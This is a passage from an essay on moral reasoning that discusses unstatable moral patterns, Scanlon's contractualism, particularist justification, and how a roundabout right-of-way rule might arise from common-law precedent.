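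Marcello Guarini, who trained the networks to classify killings, calls a principle *surveyable* if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he imagines a principle that fills 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes, and suspects that even one volume would be too long. The limit depends on human minds, and computers can handle much more. Guarini estimates that 200 million lines of code would fill about 1,000 volumes, and one version of the Debian operating system had more than that. A machine might therefore use an unsurveyable principle to reach verdicts.

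But Guarini assumes that an unsurveyable account of what makes cases alike could have no part in "the game of asking for and giving reasons". He does not argue for this at length, but the reason is easy to see. When you ask Patty for a reason, you want something that you can consider and then accept or dispute. She would not be giving you that if she handed you 1,000 volumes, even if a passage somewhere in them excused her. Guarini also writes in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) that a network like his cannot offer reasons by itself, although another process could use its groupings to find similar cases.

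A pattern can be unsurveyable as a whole even though people can easily state parts of it. In one of Guarini's examples, it is permissible for Habib to promise to take Jasmine to a parade, largely because he is her father. It would be wrong for a stranger to make her the same promise without consulting her parents, even if making it increased overall happiness. Guarini doubts there is a surveyable account, in non-moral terms, of all the family, professional and other relationships that affect which promises people may make, because there are so many. Yet Habib could easily tell the stranger that he was wrong to make the promise because he hardly knows Jasmine and didn't ask her parents. The stranger could deny either point, or argue that it doesn't matter.

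### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which he set out in 1998, seems to require more than this. On his theory, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles for the general regulation of behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. Patty might propose the principle that people may break a promise to help with a harvest whenever they would rather do something else. Farmers could reasonably reject this, because they would lose their farms for other people's convenience. They would have much less reason to reject a principle that allows people to break such a promise when they must do so to save a child's life.

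You can hardly use this test to decide whether to accept a pattern if you cannot tell what the pattern would allow others to do to you. You could ask Patty for her verdicts on hundreds of other cases and object if they always favoured landowners over tenants. But you would then be objecting to a feature of the pattern that you could state, and you would still have little idea what her verdicts would be in the next hundred cases.

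The test demands less of a person who only wants to judge whether an act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of Scanlon's theory as an account of what "wrong" means. On this version, someone who calls an act wrong is committed to the view that some principles forbid it, but she need not be able to state or even discover them. Patty could therefore be right that some principle nobody could reasonably reject permits what she did, without knowing which principle it is. Her act would then be justifiable, even though she had not justified it to you.

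Scanlon's test still requires judgement, since people have to decide which objections are reasonable. It also covers only what people owe to each other. Scanlon accepts that some moral thinking, such as that about animals and the environment, does not fit his theory well. Someone who could not say why destroying an ancient forest is wrong might still owe other people an explanation for cutting it down, but the wrongness might not depend on a principle of Scanlon's kind.

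### Pointing to the features of the case

Particularists think that people can justify a verdict without stating a principle. In one of Dancy's examples, a father tells his child not to take flowers from the garden next door because that would be stealing. Dancy thinks the father is pointing out what matters most about the case, that the flowers belong to somebody else, rather than relying on an unspoken premise that stealing is always wrong. Likewise, if Patty told you that her sister had collapsed that morning and nobody else could look after her, you would probably accept this without asking for a rule about sisters.

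If you didn't accept it, she could remind you of the day your father collapsed and you abandoned a market stall you had promised to mind. Nobody blamed you. The legal scholar Scott Brewer thought that such a comparison must involve deduction from a rule at some point, and called those who denied this "mystics". Guarini replies that many researchers who build computer models of legal reasoning don't treat comparisons as deductions, and that their work isn't mystical.

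However, Patty has to say what makes the two cases alike, because any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways. As Guarini points out, the people in both cases are not identical to one fish, or to two fish, and so on. Patty presumably means that in both cases a close relative was in danger and nobody else could help. Like the comparison that reassured Jack about his broken promise, this one relies on a general claim, though one with exceptions.

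Suppose you then learn that Patty's sister also collapsed last year, on a day when Patty had promised to help another neighbour, and that Patty went to help him anyway. Dancy describes several views of what she would need to defend treating the two cases differently. A generalist might demand a principle that distinguishes them, while a particularist might ask only for a reason. Others would require only that there be some relevant difference, even if Patty has no idea what it is.

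That last view suits a pattern that nobody can state, and if Patty's judgement is perfect, there must be a difference. But "there is a difference, though I can't say what" would be a poor answer, because she could say the same if she just liked the other neighbour more. She would only need to tell you that last year her brother-in-law was at home to look after her sister. You would then know what made the difference, even if neither of you could list everything else that might have made one.

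Since Patty can't describe the pattern, she may be mistaken about what led her to treat the cases differently. Her justification could still hold, because you can judge whether her brother-in-law's being at home is a good reason and find out whether he was there.

### From accidents to a right of way

Judges in common-law countries such as England often have to justify their decisions by pointing to earlier cases. A pattern in those cases can eventually become a rule. In *The Snake and the Roundabout*, Kellogg (2016) imagines how this might have happened at the first English roundabout, before there was any rule about who should wait.

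Ms Quickly dashes into the roundabout, and a lorry hits her. She sues the lorry's owner, and the driver counter-sues. No rule limits the arguments, so her barrister can mention that she was late for church, that she has an unblemished driving record, and that the lorry was carrying scandalous literature. The other side can reply that the driver's livelihood is at stake and that he is much poorer than she is. They can also argue that her good record counts against her, because such an experienced driver should have known better.

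Kellogg thinks that the rule probably emerged gradually. Crashes continued, and cautious drivers began to wait before entering. As more disputes came to court, judges paid less and less attention to the drivers' characters, purposes and wealth. Eventually the authorities adopted a rule, based on what the cautious drivers were already doing, that vehicles already in the roundabout have the right of way. Ms Quickly would now clearly be in the wrong, even if she was late for church.

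Kellogg calls such reasons "retired". He concludes that particularism and generalism are stages of moral inquiry. A new problem looks the way particularists describe it, with an open-ended list of considerations that can count either way, but people who face the problem repeatedly settle on a rule.

He traces this idea to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. According to Kellogg's abstract on the Legal History Blog (2014), Holmes took from Mill the idea of reasoning directly from one case to another. In an 1870 paper, Holmes added that general rules emerge as people come to agree on how to classify what they repeatedly experience. In *Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. and Legal Logic*, Kellogg stresses that for Holmes this process also involved people outside the courts, like the cautious drivers at the roundabout.

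A particularist could accept most of this story. Ms Quickly's lateness is still a reason for her to hurry. But other drivers now expect her to wait, and holists would expect a new circumstance like this to affect how much her reasons count. Kellogg also applies his account only to recurring problems. It is much less clear that people could settle on a rule for comforting a widowed colleague, or would want to.

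### What makes the rule binding

Courts can decide a long series of cases the same way without being bound to decide the next one that way. Suppose French and English courts had both consistently decided against drivers who entered roundabouts without waiting. In France, where earlier decisions are not legally binding, a judge who noticed this would still be free to decide the next case differently. An English judge would not be free to if the earlier decisions came from a higher court. The regularity is the same in both countries, so it can't be what makes the English decisions binding. They bind because English judges treat precedent as authoritative. For the same reason, a single decision by the highest court can bind the lower courts, although one case is not a regularity.

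Even though he worked within a system of precedent, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo still asked himself when he should refuse to follow a precedent and how, if there was none, he should arrive at a rule that would become one. A pattern that nobody can state would be little help with either question. Suppose that a program trained on thousands of past judgments could predict the outcome of Ms Quickly's case better than any lawyer, but nobody could say how. Her barrister might sensibly use it to advise her to settle. He could not use it to persuade the judge, because a prediction of how she is likely to decide is not a reason for her to decide that way.

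A rule that is binding in law may still lack moral authority. For centuries English courts treated a wife's earnings as her husband's property. The decisions were consistent and judges considered themselves bound by them, but this did not make it fair for a husband to take the money. The roundabout rule has a better claim to be morally binding because what drivers expect of each other affects who gets hurt, as it does when they pull out of side streets. If the courts had given the right of way to vehicles entering the roundabout, and drivers had come to rely on that, the lorry driver would have been the one who should have waited.
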